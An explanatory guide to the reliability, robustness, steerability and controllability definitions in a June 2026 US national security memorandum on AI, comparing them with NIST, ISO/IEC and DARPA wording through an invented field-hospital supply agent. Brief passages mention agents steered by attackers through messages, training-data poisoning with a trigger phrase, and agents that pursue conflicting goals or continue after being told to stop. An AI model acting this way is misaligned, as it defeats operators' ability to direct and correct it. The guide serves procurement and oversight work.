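# Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability of AI systems: how governments define them and how to write requirements with them

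## The June 2026 US memorandum and its four definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a directive on how the US military and intelligence agencies adopt and use artificial intelligence. He ordered those agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he gave each word a one-sentence definition. Roughly, a reliable system does its job under the conditions its buyers specified, and a robust one keeps doing it when conditions change. People can direct a steerable system toward the objectives they choose, and they can monitor a controllable system and intervene when something goes wrong. The four words overlap in everyday speech, but a contract has to distinguish them because each calls for a different test.

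The directive is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a president's order to the executive branch on national security. The name of the series changes with the administration. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). The name makes no legal difference. According to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, a presidential directive has the same substantive effect as an executive order and stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a later president acts. The four definitions are therefore standing policy, though the memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced lasted less than twenty months.

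### Origin and reach

The memorandum grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its contract, one on lethal autonomous weapons and one on domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that he had "absolutely no question" that the memorandum came out of this dispute (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026). In the same article, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, emphasized a broader worry about the government's dependence on single suppliers. The two accounts are broadly compatible,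 and they explain why the paragraph that contains the four words also bans suppliers from keeping the power to disable or alter a system without government approval.

The June 2026 memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden issued on 24 October 2024. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance, so requirements that still cite it refer to a withdrawn text. The official reason, given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, is that NSM-25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Michael Horowitz, who helped write Biden-era policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change apart from the rhetoric. The vocabulary did change, however, as the list of definitions in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership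 in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes AI safety and AI security but none of the four words.

The memorandum binds the "national security enterprise", which includes the Department of War, the Intelligence Community, and any other agency that builds, deploys or uses national security systems or has some other part in national security. (The Department of Defense took Department of War as a secondary name in September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.) On a literal reading, the memorandum covers even a logistics tool in the Department of War, because it names the department outright and the duty to assure the four properties applies to "all AI technologies adopted". The tool would not have to count as a national security system. One part of that term's legal definition excludes routine business applications such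 as payroll and logistics, according to the *national security system* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency.

The memorandum is an order to officials and affects companies only indirectly, through their contracts. Its closing provisions create no right enforceable in court against the government or anyone else. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum guides the officials who negotiate contracts, "but it depends on the contract you write". The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the policy into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy section, where the four terms appear. Commentators read this rule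 as aimed at companies that restrict government use. Its wording is broad enough to cover a supplier that repeatedly ignored the four properties, though no source reports an agency using it that way.

### Where the four words do their work

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) uses the four words in two places. The first is section 2(c), "Assurance", one of four policy pillars alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It directs agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and that it operates in accordance with law, policy and guidance.

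The phrase "designed to be" in section 2(c) is weaker than it first appears, because a supplier can design a system to be reliable and still deliver one that breaks down every week. Design documents record the engineers' intentions, but only tests on the finished system can show whether they achieved them. Summaries of the memorandum tend to omit the qualifier. The White House fact sheet described the aim as assuring that "fielded systems are robust, steerable, controllable", which refers to systems in use and leaves out reliability. Crowell & Moring likewise wrote that the AI "must be" all four. The stricter version is the better policy, but anyone who wants it has to write it into the requirement because section 2(c) does not include it.

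The same paragraph requires agencies to use testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability". Reliability is the only one of the four terms in that list. This may well be an accident of drafting, since confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three aims in the memorandum's own definition of AI security, and reliability and interoperability seem to have been added to them. Even so, an official who wants a robustness test, or a demonstration that operators can stop a system, cannot use that sentence to justify the demand. The memorandum left the methods for such tests to follow-up documents.

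The four properties also appear in section 5(d), which requires agencies to prioritize research and development of technologies that enable them "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections". The White House attached no money to this, and agencies carry out the memorandum as far as appropriations allow. An earlier section requires agencies to assure that every AI system they adopt is designed for the same properties. The two requirements are compatible, since aircraft makers likewise researched metal fatigue while selling aircraft. But the research requirement suggests that some properties worth demanding, above all steerability, may still lack an established method for delivering or measuring them.

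### The four definitions

Section 6 contains the definitions. They are short enough to reproduce almost in full, and each leaves out details that anyone writing a requirement must supply.

| Property | Definition in section 6 | What a requirement has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | what "required" performance is, and which conditions |
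| Robustness | a system's ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even "outside intended operating conditions" | which level, and how far outside |
| Steerability | the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" toward "a given set of objectives" | which objectives, and who may set them |
| Controllability | the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and to "take corrective action as needed" | who monitors, what action, and how fast |

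The table defines reliability and robustness as abilities *of a system*, but steerability and controllability as abilities to do something *to* a system, and the White House did not say whose abilities they are. They might belong to the operator (the unit that runs the system and answers for its use) or to the supplier (the company that built it and may still be able to change it). The distinction matters in practice because two units could run identical software and have different degrees of control over it, if one keeps a trained person at the screen overnight and the other does not.

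The definition of steerability needs the closest reading. The memorandum does not explain "internal behavior", and the phrase is a little odd, since behavior is usually what an observer sees from outside. It could mean the computation inside a model, or the intermediate steps a system takes before acting, such as drafting a plan or deciding which records to look up. Under either reading, people must be able to shape behavior, and the objectives are "given", so they are set elsewhere.

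A person probably sets those objectives. The memorandum takes its definition of AI from a statute, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022), which describes AI as a "machine-based system" that works for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The similar wording does not prove that section 6 refers to the same human-defined objectives, but it is the best evidence available.

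The definition mentions "internal behavior" but not internal *objectives*, meaning goals that the system holds as its own, though it is easy to confuse the two. Even expert readers add things to the definition. In his half of the piece by Nguyen and Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, explains steerability and controllability as "steerable to the commander's intent" and "controllable when it drifts". Those are sensible aims for a military system, but section 6 does not mention a commander, intent or drift. A supplier can show that operators can redirect a system from one stated set of objectives to another by changing the objectives and recording what the system does. It is much harder to show that the system has no goals of its own that compete with the stated ones. An official who wants that second kind of evidence has to ask for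 it explicitly.

### An invented supply agent and the basic terms

These definitions are brief, so an example makes them easier to judge. The *supply agent* and its figures are invented. It is an AI agent, meaning software built around an AI model that carries out tasks itself instead of only answering questions. The Department of War uses it to keep field hospitals stocked. It issues 1,000 medical supply orders a day to 40 hospitals, an average of 25 each. In normal use, one order in 1,000 is wrong, meaning it has the wrong item, quantity or hospital. That is about one wrong order a day across the network, or one every 40 days for an average hospital.

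The agent is a *system*, and the *model* is one part of it. The model is the trained component that reads a stock report and proposes an order. The system also includes the stock database, the permission to send orders, any automatic limits on quantity, and the screen where the operator watches. NSM-25 makes the same distinction when it refers to AI models and "the systems that integrate them". All four definitions in the new memorandum are about systems. If a hospital runs short of saline because the database is two days out of date, the system has failed even if the model reasoned perfectly from the data it had. A supplier's test scores for the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

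A *requirement* states what a system must do, in terms that someone can check. "The agent shall not send any order for an item that is missing from the receiving hospital's approved list" is a requirement, because a tester can compare the order log with the lists and count the violations. "The agent shall be accurate" is too vague to check. A *failure* is any occasion when the system does not meet a requirement, so the requirements determine what counts as a failure. If an order for antibiotics goes out six hours late, the agent has failed only if somebody wrote down a deadline. The memorandum defines reliability as performance "as required, without failure", so reliability in this sense is only as good as the list of requirements used to assess it.

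The *intended operating conditions* are the written list of inputs, environments and uses for which a system is approved. For the supply agent, the list might include stock reports in the standard format, a working network link, and demand within the past year's range. A mass-casualty event that triples demand for blood would fall outside the list, as would a forged stock report. The memorandum uses the phrase in its definition of robustness but does not define it or require anyone to write such a list. Without one, a tester cannot tell whether the agent's poor performance is a failure of reliability or of robustness.

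*Verification* and *validation* are the two terms people most often confuse. Verification checks the system against its written requirements, while validation checks whether a system that meets them does what its users need in the real setting. Suppose the agent is required to restock each hospital to last month's average use, and does so exactly. It passes verification. Then fighting moves closer to one of the hospitals, last month's average no longer reflects what that hospital needs, and its surgeons run out of anaesthetic. Validation should have exposed this problem, which verification could not catch because the requirements themselves were wrong. US agencies group the two with testing and evaluation under the abbreviation TEVV.

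The term *high assurance* comes from outside the memorandum. It describes systems that people may use only after strong evidence that dangerous failures are very rare. Whether the supply agent belongs in that class depends on what its wrong orders do, and its error rate of one in 1,000 doesn't measure that. An extra carton of bandages is a nuisance, but blood of the wrong type can kill if it goes to a ward where nobody checks the label again. If one wrong order in 100 were that dangerous, the agent would make a potentially lethal error about every 100 days, even with 99.9 percent of its orders correct.

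## Deciding which of the four properties a requirement is about

The quickest way to tell which property a requirement is about is to imagine what a tester would have to do to check it. Answering the following four questions in order is enough to classify most requirements.

1. Does it set the results the system must produce under its intended operating conditions? Then it concerns reliability. The tester keeps to those conditions and counts failures.
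2. Does it set the results the system must produce as conditions change? Then it concerns robustness. The tester changes the conditions and compares results.
3. Does it concern people's ability to set what the system pursues? Then it concerns steerability. The tester changes the objective and checks whether the behavior follows.
4. Does it concern people's ability to notice and correct what the system does? Then it concerns controllability. The tester causes a fault and times the people who have to catch it.

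A requirement that gets a yes to two questions mixes two properties, and its author should split it.

Robustness also covers changes within the list of operating conditions, because the White House definition includes conditions outside the list but isn't limited to them. Suppose the supply agent's list includes any demand within the past year's range. A limit on wrong orders across that range is a reliability requirement. A rule that the error rate at the top of the range be at most twice the rate at the bottom is a robustness requirement, because it compares one condition with another. A draft standard on robustness testing from ISO/IEC (2025), two international standards bodies, includes both in-domain and out-of-domain robustness.

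Steerability and controllability are harder to separate, partly because researchers use the words in overlapping ways. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines steerability as an agent's ability to "expose and respond to human control signals" during a task, which seems to include a stop button. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, count redirecting a running system as part of controllability. Under the memorandum's definitions, it helps to ask whether the requirement would still make sense if the system never made a mistake. An operator might still want to switch the supply agent from lowest cost to largest reserve, so a requirement to allow that is about steerability, while canceling an order for the wrong blood type presupposes an error, so a requirement to allow that is about controllability.

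The table sorts eight requirements for the supply agent.

| Requirement | Property | Reason, or how to split it |
|---|---|---|
| With stock reports in the standard format, at most one order in 1,000 shall be wrong. | Reliability | It fixes the conditions and limits failures. |
| With a working network link, the agent shall send each order within two hours of the stock report. | Reliability | Lateness is a failure too, under a listed condition. |
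| If demand for blood triples, at most three orders in 1,000 shall be wrong. | Robustness | The tester has to change the demand. |
| If a hospital rewords a request without changing its meaning, the order shall stay the same. | Robustness | The tester has to change the wording. |
| When the operator changes the priority from cost to reserves, new orders shall follow it within an hour. | Steerability | The tester has to change the objective. |
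| The duty operator shall be able to cancel any order within ten minutes of its issue. | Controllability | It concerns correcting what the agent did. |
| The agent shall keep ordering correctly during a network outage and keep the operator informed. | Robustness and controllability | Set an error limit for outages. Separately, set a deadline for the alert and give the operator a way to pause the agent. |
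| The agent shall carry out the commander's current priorities without error. | Steerability and reliability | Test whether orders follow a change of priority. Separately, limit wrong orders under a fixed priority. |

If the outage requirement were not split, the department could not tell from a "fail" whether to call the supplier's engineers or retrain the night shift.

### What steerability and controllability depend on

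Steerability and controllability describe what people can do to a system, so they depend on the operators, their tools and their authority. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues) likewise classifies the operator's ability to intervene as an effect of the environment on the system, separate from internal characteristics such as interpretability.

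Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. To control the supply agent, a clerk watching it at three in the morning has to see the order, recognize that 400 units of blood is too many for a small hospital, and have both a cancel button and permission to press it. In control theory, as *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it, the controller senses only a readout, never the system's internal state. If the clerk's screen shows how many units the agent ordered but not their blood type, the clerk has no control over blood-type errors, even with a working cancel button.

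A controllability requirement usually binds both the supplier and the organization using the system. The draft European standard *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (CEN, 2025) distinguishes a *control point*, such as a switch, from a *controller*, the authorized person or other external agent who uses it. The supplier can build a function that cancels orders, but only the department can put someone at the desk overnight and let that person use the function without waking a superior. If the requirement is addressed to the supplier alone, the supplier can meet it and there may still be nobody able to cancel an order.

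Control also depends on who holds it, as Chin and colleagues stress, so a requirement has to specify whether it means the operator's control or the supplier's. The same is true of steerability. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes authorized steerability, which builders and users have, from unauthorized steerability, which lets attackers draw out forbidden behavior. An agent that accepts new priorities from any message in its inbox is highly steerable in both senses. A steerability requirement should name the people whose priorities the agent must follow and state what it must do with priorities from anyone else.

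### Having one property without another

Evidence for one property is poor evidence for the next, as four versions of the supply agent show.

An agent can be reliable but not robust. For example, hospitals might send their requests on a standard form, as the operating conditions specify, and the agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong. Then a hospital under fire starts sending hurried notes, and the agent gets one in 20 of those orders wrong. Wording is a realistic weak point. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by introducing technical faults, such as failed tool calls, and by rephrasing instructions without changing their meaning. Most of the models coped well with the faults, but many remained sensitive to the rephrasing. The study's overall "reliability" score averages robustness with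 consistency and predictability, so a buyer cannot use it to tell how well an agent performs under the listed conditions alone.

An agent that is robust but not steerable would keep its error rate steady despite hurried notes, tripled demand and a failing network. Suppose it restocks every hospital to last month's average use. When the medical command decides to keep ten days of blood in reserve, the operators enter the new objective, but the agent's orders don't change. The agent still passes its robustness tests, because they score orders against the old objective. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals that conflict with what its users intend.

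The operators could also have an agent that is steerable but not controllable. It adopts each new priority within the hour, but it sends orders straight to the warehouse, and the operators' screen updates only at midnight. One morning it orders 1,000 cartons of saline instead of 100. By the time the operators find out, the trucks have left and nobody can recall them. Telling the agent to order less saline will change its future orders, but it won't stop this delivery.

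The controllable but unreliable agent gets 50 orders a day wrong, one in 20, and holds every order until a clerk approves it. If the clerk catches all 50, the hospitals never notice. Rabanser and colleagues credit this kind of review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. But at a minute per order, checking all 1,000 daily orders takes nearly 17 hours. Review also makes it unclear what "system" covers in the memorandum's definitions. If the clerk is part of the system, the system may be reliable even though the software is not. A reliability requirement should therefore state whether its limit applies before or after the clerk's review.

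Some designs may gain one property at the expense of another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention swarms, in which many simple machines work without a central controller. Swarms have a reputation for being more robust than centralized systems but less controllable.

### The movable boundary between reliability and robustness

The list of intended operating conditions determines which failures count against reliability, so anyone who can rewrite the list can reclassify failures. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of a speech recognizer built for German as spoken in Germany. Its performance on Austrian German is a matter of out-of-domain robustness. If the developer had included Austrian German in the intended domain, the same mistakes would have been failures in ordinary use.

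A supplier can exploit this by narrowing the listed conditions after the agent fails. Suppose the supply agent's contract allows one wrong order in 1,000 under the listed conditions, and in one month the agent gets 90 of 30,000 orders wrong, three times the limit. The supplier finds that 70 of the 90 mistakes came from 3,000 orders that relied on stock reports more than a day old. The original list set no limit on a report's age, so the supplier adds a condition that reports must be less than 24 hours old. Under the new list, the agent made 20 mistakes in 27,000 orders, which is fewer than one in 1,000, so it passes. The other 70 mistakes now concern robustness. If the contract has no robustness requirement for old reports, those mistakes don't breach it, even though the hospitals received the same 90 wrong orders.

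Narrowing a list can be legitimate. A supplier that learns its agent handles old reports badly should tell the buyer, and the ISO/IEC draft lets developers adjust the domain during design and development. But it also requires them to document the domain and to set the pass threshold before the assessment. A change made before the test helps the buyer understand what the system can do, but one made afterward can turn a fail into a pass.

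Aviation engineers keep two lists, which makes narrowing easier to spot. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes the *operational domain* as all the foreseeable conditions in which a product has to do its job. The *operational design domain* is the part of it that engineers assign to a particular system. According to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), they can assign a machine-learning component the whole domain or only a portion. For the supply agent, the department would write the broader list and include old reports, because field networks fail. If the supplier then excluded old reports from the narrower list, the department could see that somebody else would have to place 3,000 orders a month, or 100 a day. It could assign a clerk to place those orders, demand robustness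 to old reports, or refuse the change.

Suppliers often write the narrower list themselves. For automated vehicles, a document from DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, assigns this task to "the manufacturer or other entity". The same document cites a French traffic rule that requires the vehicle to prompt the driver to take over when the conditions of use no longer hold, which makes exclusions harder to hide. A similar rule for the supply agent would require it to hand a clerk any order that relies on an old report. The supplier could still narrow the list, but the clerk would see a handover each time an exclusion applied.

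The list also has to be specific enough to apply. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a railway example in which experts set limits on the brightness, rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and shift (up to 5 millimeters) of the images an AI system would inspect. A tester can check any image against those limits. If the experts had written "normal field conditions" instead, the supplier could have argued after every failure that the conditions had not been normal.

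Even a careful list of conditions will leave some disputes. Such lists can only approximate real conditions, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) acknowledges. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot specify the conditions in full, and that the limits of the system may not match the limits of the model's data. For example, an order for children's medicines might satisfy every listed condition even though the model saw few such orders in training. If the model gets it wrong, the supplier may call the order an unfamiliar input, but the buyer approved the list and not the training data, so the mistake is a reliability failure. The contract should make the written list decisive and require the buyer's approval for any change to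 it. After a change, the supplier should report results under both the old list and the new one.

### Accuracy, safety, security and alignment

Requirements often also use the words accuracy, safety, security and alignment, but none of these can replace the memorandum's terms. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts a definition of accuracy as the closeness of a result to the true value. An agent that forecasts demand accurately can still be unreliable if it sends its orders late. Safety means not endangering life, health, property or the environment, and a reliable agent may still endanger them if its requirements are wrong. Security is protection against attack and unauthorized access, and it overlaps with robustness when the attack is a misleading input, such as a forged stock report. Li and colleagues use alignment to mean training a model to follow human preferences and rules,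 and they argue that an aligned agent may still carry on when an operator orders it to stop.

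## Comparing official definitions before citing one

After identifying the property a requirement covers, the drafter still has to specify in the contract whose definition of it applies. A US national security buyer would naturally use the memorandum's wording. But a supplier's test reports may use NIST or ISO/IEC definitions, and an accurate report on "reliability" under those definitions may not show whether the system meets the contract's requirement.

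### Two changes to the standard wording

The White House named no source for its definitions, but those of reliability and robustness match almost word for word the ones NIST quotes in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. NIST took them from ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022).

The White House definitions differ from the standard's by a few words. The standard defines a reliable item as one that performs as required "for a given time interval", and the White House left those words out. The standard defines a robust system as one that maintains "its level" of performance. The White House changed this to "a level" and added that the circumstances include those "outside intended operating conditions".

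The missing interval matters because an AI system's results can get worse after it passes its tests. Emelia Probasco gave an example in a 2022 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. An algorithm that has to recognize mobile missile carriers 99.99 percent of the time might drop to 98 percent and mistake the rest for civilian vehicles such as buses. If the supply agent's contract only repeated the memorandum's definition, the supplier could test the agent for a week in January, find one wrong order in 1,000, and argue in July that it had met the requirement, whatever the error rate was by then. Nothing in the memorandum stops the buyer from adding an interval.

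The length of the interval also affects whether a system meets the requirement. Suppose the limit is one wrong order in 1,000. For eleven months the agent gets 15 of its 30,000 monthly orders wrong, and in the twelfth it gets 180 wrong. Over the year that makes 345 wrong orders in 360,000, just inside the limit, although the error rate in the last month was six times the limit. NIST's commentary allows the period to be as long as the system's entire lifetime, and one bad month would then affect the overall rate even less.

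The phrase "without failure" in the standard's definition is also hard to apply literally. An agent that randomly gets one order in 1,000 wrong has about a 37 percent chance of completing a day of 1,000 orders without a mistake, and less than a one in a trillion chance of completing 30 such days. If every wrong order counts as a failure, the agent will almost certainly fail over any interval long enough to be useful in a contract. The contract therefore has to define failure as exceeding an error limit over the interval. This is roughly how Probasco reads the definition when she treats reliability as a steady error rate.

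For robustness, the two changes have opposite effects. The memorandum's "a level" is looser than the standard's "its level". Under the standard's wording, the supply agent would have to keep to one wrong order in 1,000 even when demand for blood tripled. Under the memorandum's, the department could accept three in 1,000, which is more realistic. But an agent that gets half its orders wrong is also maintaining "a level", so the contract needs to state the acceptable error rate.

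The words about operating conditions make the memorandum's definition stricter than the standard's. A supplier bound by the standard's wording could argue that "a variety of circumstances" means only those on the approved list, and the memorandum rules that argument out. NIST's commentary already extends robustness to uses not initially anticipated, but the point is harder to dispute when it is in the definition itself. However, the White House set no outer limit. If the contract doesn't set one either, the parties can end up arguing over whether the agent should have coped with a tenfold rise in demand or a week without a network.

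NIST's commentary adds that a robust system in an unexpected setting should act in ways that minimize potential harm to people. The memorandum lacks this, and a drafter may want to borrow it. Suppose demand rises tenfold and the agent stops ordering and passes everything to the clerks. Under the memorandum's wording it has failed, because it did not maintain its performance, though stopping may have been the best thing it could do. A contract can require both kinds of behavior by setting an error limit for demand up to triple the usual level and requiring a handover to clerks beyond that.

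### How much "reliable" covers

Other official texts use *reliable* much more broadly. ISO/IEC 25059, a standard for specifying and measuring the quality of AI systems, makes robustness a part of reliability, as ISO/IEC (2023) notes in a standard on testing neural networks. NIST discusses accuracy, reliability and robustness under the heading "valid and reliable". The Pentagon's "reliable" principle, adopted in 2020, covers the safety, security and effectiveness of a system within its defined uses.

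A supplier that uses the word "reliable" in a report could mean any of these definitions. The buyer should ask for the separate results, as with the combined score that Rabanser and colleagues calculated.

Citing a standard by number may not be precise enough either. The ISO/IEC vocabulary, TS 5723, has two entries for reliability because its editors kept more than one definition of some terms for use in different fields. A contract that refers to "reliability as defined in TS 5723" therefore does not specify which entry applies. NIST is revising its framework, so a reference without a version number could change meaning during the contract. Copying the chosen wording into the contract avoids both problems.

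### Controllability as intervention, with or without monitoring

The standards differ more over controllability. NIST's framework has no entry for it. The nearest text is under "safe", where NIST lists the ability to shut down or modify a system that deviates from its intended function, or to have a human intervene in it. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines controllability as the property that "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning", wording taken from the bodies' general AI glossary, ISO/IEC 22989.

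The ISO/IEC definition does not require monitoring. Suppose the only way to stop the supply agent is to unplug its server, and nobody can see its orders until midnight. The agent is controllable in the ISO/IEC sense because someone outside the system can intervene, but it is not controllable under the memorandum because its operators cannot monitor its "operation and outcomes" in time to act on them.

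The ISO/IEC wording is clearer, though, about who intervenes. "Another external agent" can be a machine, so a second AI system that cancels suspicious orders would count. The White House left this open, and a buyer who wants a person to be able to cancel orders has to write "a person" in the requirement.

CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, divides intervention into two properties. *User controllability* is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in good time. *Intervenability* is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard. The draft classes user controllability under ease of use and intervenability under security. For example, user controllability lets a pharmacist correct the quantity on an order before it leaves, while intervenability lets a duty operator halt all blood orders after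 discovering a forged stock report. Both definitions include timeliness, which the memorandum's does not, but neither sets a time limit, so the contract has to specify one. Another specification, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers how to achieve controllability, including the process and cost of transferring control.

The closest match to the memorandum's wording comes from general engineering. The CEN draft repeats an older definition of the verb *control*: to monitor a system's output, compare it with the expected output, and take corrective action when the two differ. SEBoK's *Control (glossary)* (2025), part of an online guide to systems engineering, gives the same definition and adds one from a 2008 project management handbook. The handbook's definition ends with "recommending appropriate corrective action as needed", and the memorandum's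 ends with "take corrective action as needed". No source shows where the White House got the phrase, but the resemblance suggests that the memorandum's drafters had this engineering sense in mind, not the ISO/IEC definition for AI.

If so, they left out the useful step in which engineers compare the output with what they expected. A clerk who sees an order for 400 units of blood cannot tell whether to cancel it without knowing how much that hospital normally uses. A controllability requirement should therefore specify both the order and the expected values that appear beside it.

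The CEN draft is useful to read but too unfinished to cite. Its definition of *control* has a note about social sustainability, evidently left over from another entry. The comment period closed in March 2026, and CEN lists publication for July 2027. Until then, the one to cite is the standard's first edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024), which CEN adopted without changes. Like the draft, it covers user controllability, intervenability and robustness.

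The draft's definition of robustness is useful for comparing products but unsuitable for a contract. It defines robustness as how far a system can maintain its correctness "under any circumstances". A supplier who promised this would have to keep the agent ordering correctly even during a power failure. According to the same draft, AI systems do not usually give correct results in all the circumstances that people have observed, let alone in those they haven't.

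### The Pentagon's "governable" and a proposal for one vocabulary

Before the memorandum, the Pentagon's term for controllability was "governable", the last of the five ethical principles for AI it adopted in February 2020. Under this principle, engineers must design a system to fulfill its intended functions and to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. It must also be possible to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

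The memorandum's definition of controllability is broader than "governable" in one respect, because it allows corrective action "as needed" and not only when the system behaves in unintended ways. The supply agent in the earlier example, which restocks each hospital to last month's average use while the fighting moves closer, is doing what its designers intended, but its operators still need to stop it. A supplier could argue that "governable" doesn't entitle the operators to a stop function in that case. But "governable" calls for avoiding unintended consequences as well as detecting them, while the memorandum requires only that someone can monitor and correct the system. The older principle, "governable", therefore better supports a requirement that the agent refuse an obviously absurd order on its own.

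In her 2022 paper, Probasco proposed that the Pentagon replace most of its own terms with NIST's, which were then still in draft. She would have replaced "reliable" with NIST's narrower "reliability", because engineers have to verify safety, security and effectiveness separately, and "governable" with NIST's "safe" and "accuracy". She would have kept "responsible" and "traceable", which reflect military ideas of command and training that NIST's terms don't capture. She also wanted the Pentagon to add robustness, which was missing from its guidance, because AI systems that do well on familiar inputs often fail on unfamiliar ones, and an enemy will look for those.

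The White House followed about half of this. It adopted NIST's definitions of reliability and robustness almost word for word, and it kept control as a separate property. Keeping control separate was probably better for writing requirements, because a safety test checks for dangerous outcomes, while a controllability test checks whether the operators can catch a fault. The supply agent could pass either test and fail the other. Probasco's argument against combining safety with security and effectiveness applies equally to combining it with control.

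The other earlier US text, the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024; NSM-25, now withdrawn), is little help to a drafter. It set its objectives in terms of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It also directed the AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, to lead voluntary testing of the most advanced models for several risks, including "system autonomy". That risk is related to control, but naming it does not define controllability in a way a contract could use.

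The Pentagon's older language may change as well. The June 2026 memorandum orders national security agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with it and review them every year. It also orders an update of DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons. A requirement that cites "governable" should give the date of the document that defines the term, and the drafter should check that the document is still in force.

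### "Control" and "steerability" in AI Forge

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research guide published the same month as the memorandum, uses some of the same terms but gives them a different scope. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the AI Forge program with the National Science Foundation and a NIST center for AI standards. The guide describes the problems the government wants university teams to solve. It draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, so it probably uses the terms the way many people on both sides of a contract do.

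In the guide, *AI control* means "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". It covers five lines of research:

- building steerability into models;
- tracing where a system's components came from;
- confining agents to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can do and reach;
- correcting agents while they run;
- testing that predicts how an agent will perform in real use.

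Only the fourth is plainly controllability in the memorandum's sense. The first is steerability, and the second resembles what buyers usually call supply-chain security. A sandbox limits in advance what an agent can do, whether or not anybody is watching. An agency that asked for "AI control" and cited AI Forge would be asking for much more than monitoring and corrective action, and a supplier could reasonably charge for the extra work.

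DARPA does not formally define steerability, but the guide says a steerable model should pursue the intended outcomes, recognize when a situation exceeds its abilities, and stop to ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. The memorandum's definition does not mention uncertainty or asking for help. Under the memorandum, the supply agent is steerable if its operators can switch it from saving money to building reserves. Under AI Forge, the agent should also notice when "build reserves" is ambiguous, for instance because a hospital has no more refrigerated space for blood, and ask for guidance.

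The guide also helps interpret the memorandum's unclear phrase "internal behavior". DARPA wants steerability inside the model itself and considers "external wrappers" insufficient. It suggests methods such as further training and representation engineering, which alters the patterns inside a model that represent concepts. This supports reading "internal behavior" as the model's own computation, but only to a limited extent, because DARPA was setting research goals and the White House was defining a term for procurement. If a contract followed DARPA's reading, a supplier that redirected its agent by rewriting the agent's instructions might not qualify, even if the agent changed its orders immediately. A buyer who cares only about the orders should say so in the contract.

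The guide also uses "steer" for correcting an agent that is already going wrong, for example by overriding its instructions or taking away its access to a tool. Under the memorandum, those are corrective actions, so they belong to controllability.

DARPA defines *adversarial robustness* as maintaining integrity and intended performance "even when under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary". This covers fewer causes of disruption than the memorandum's definition of robustness, which includes bad weather and broken networks, but it sets a higher standard because it requires "intended performance" and doesn't allow an agreed lower level. It also covers attacks on the training data, which happen long before the system is in use. An attacker might plant examples that make the supply agent ignore one hospital's requests whenever a certain phrase appears. A robustness test that only varies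 demand and network quality would miss this, so the requirement has to specify which kinds of attack it covers.

DARPA plans to update the guide every six months. That suits a research agenda but makes the guide a poor reference for a five-year contract.

### Definitions outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of the foreign texts because it is law. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it matters mainly to suppliers that also sell to civilian buyers in Europe. Articles 14 and 15 apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what the system is for.

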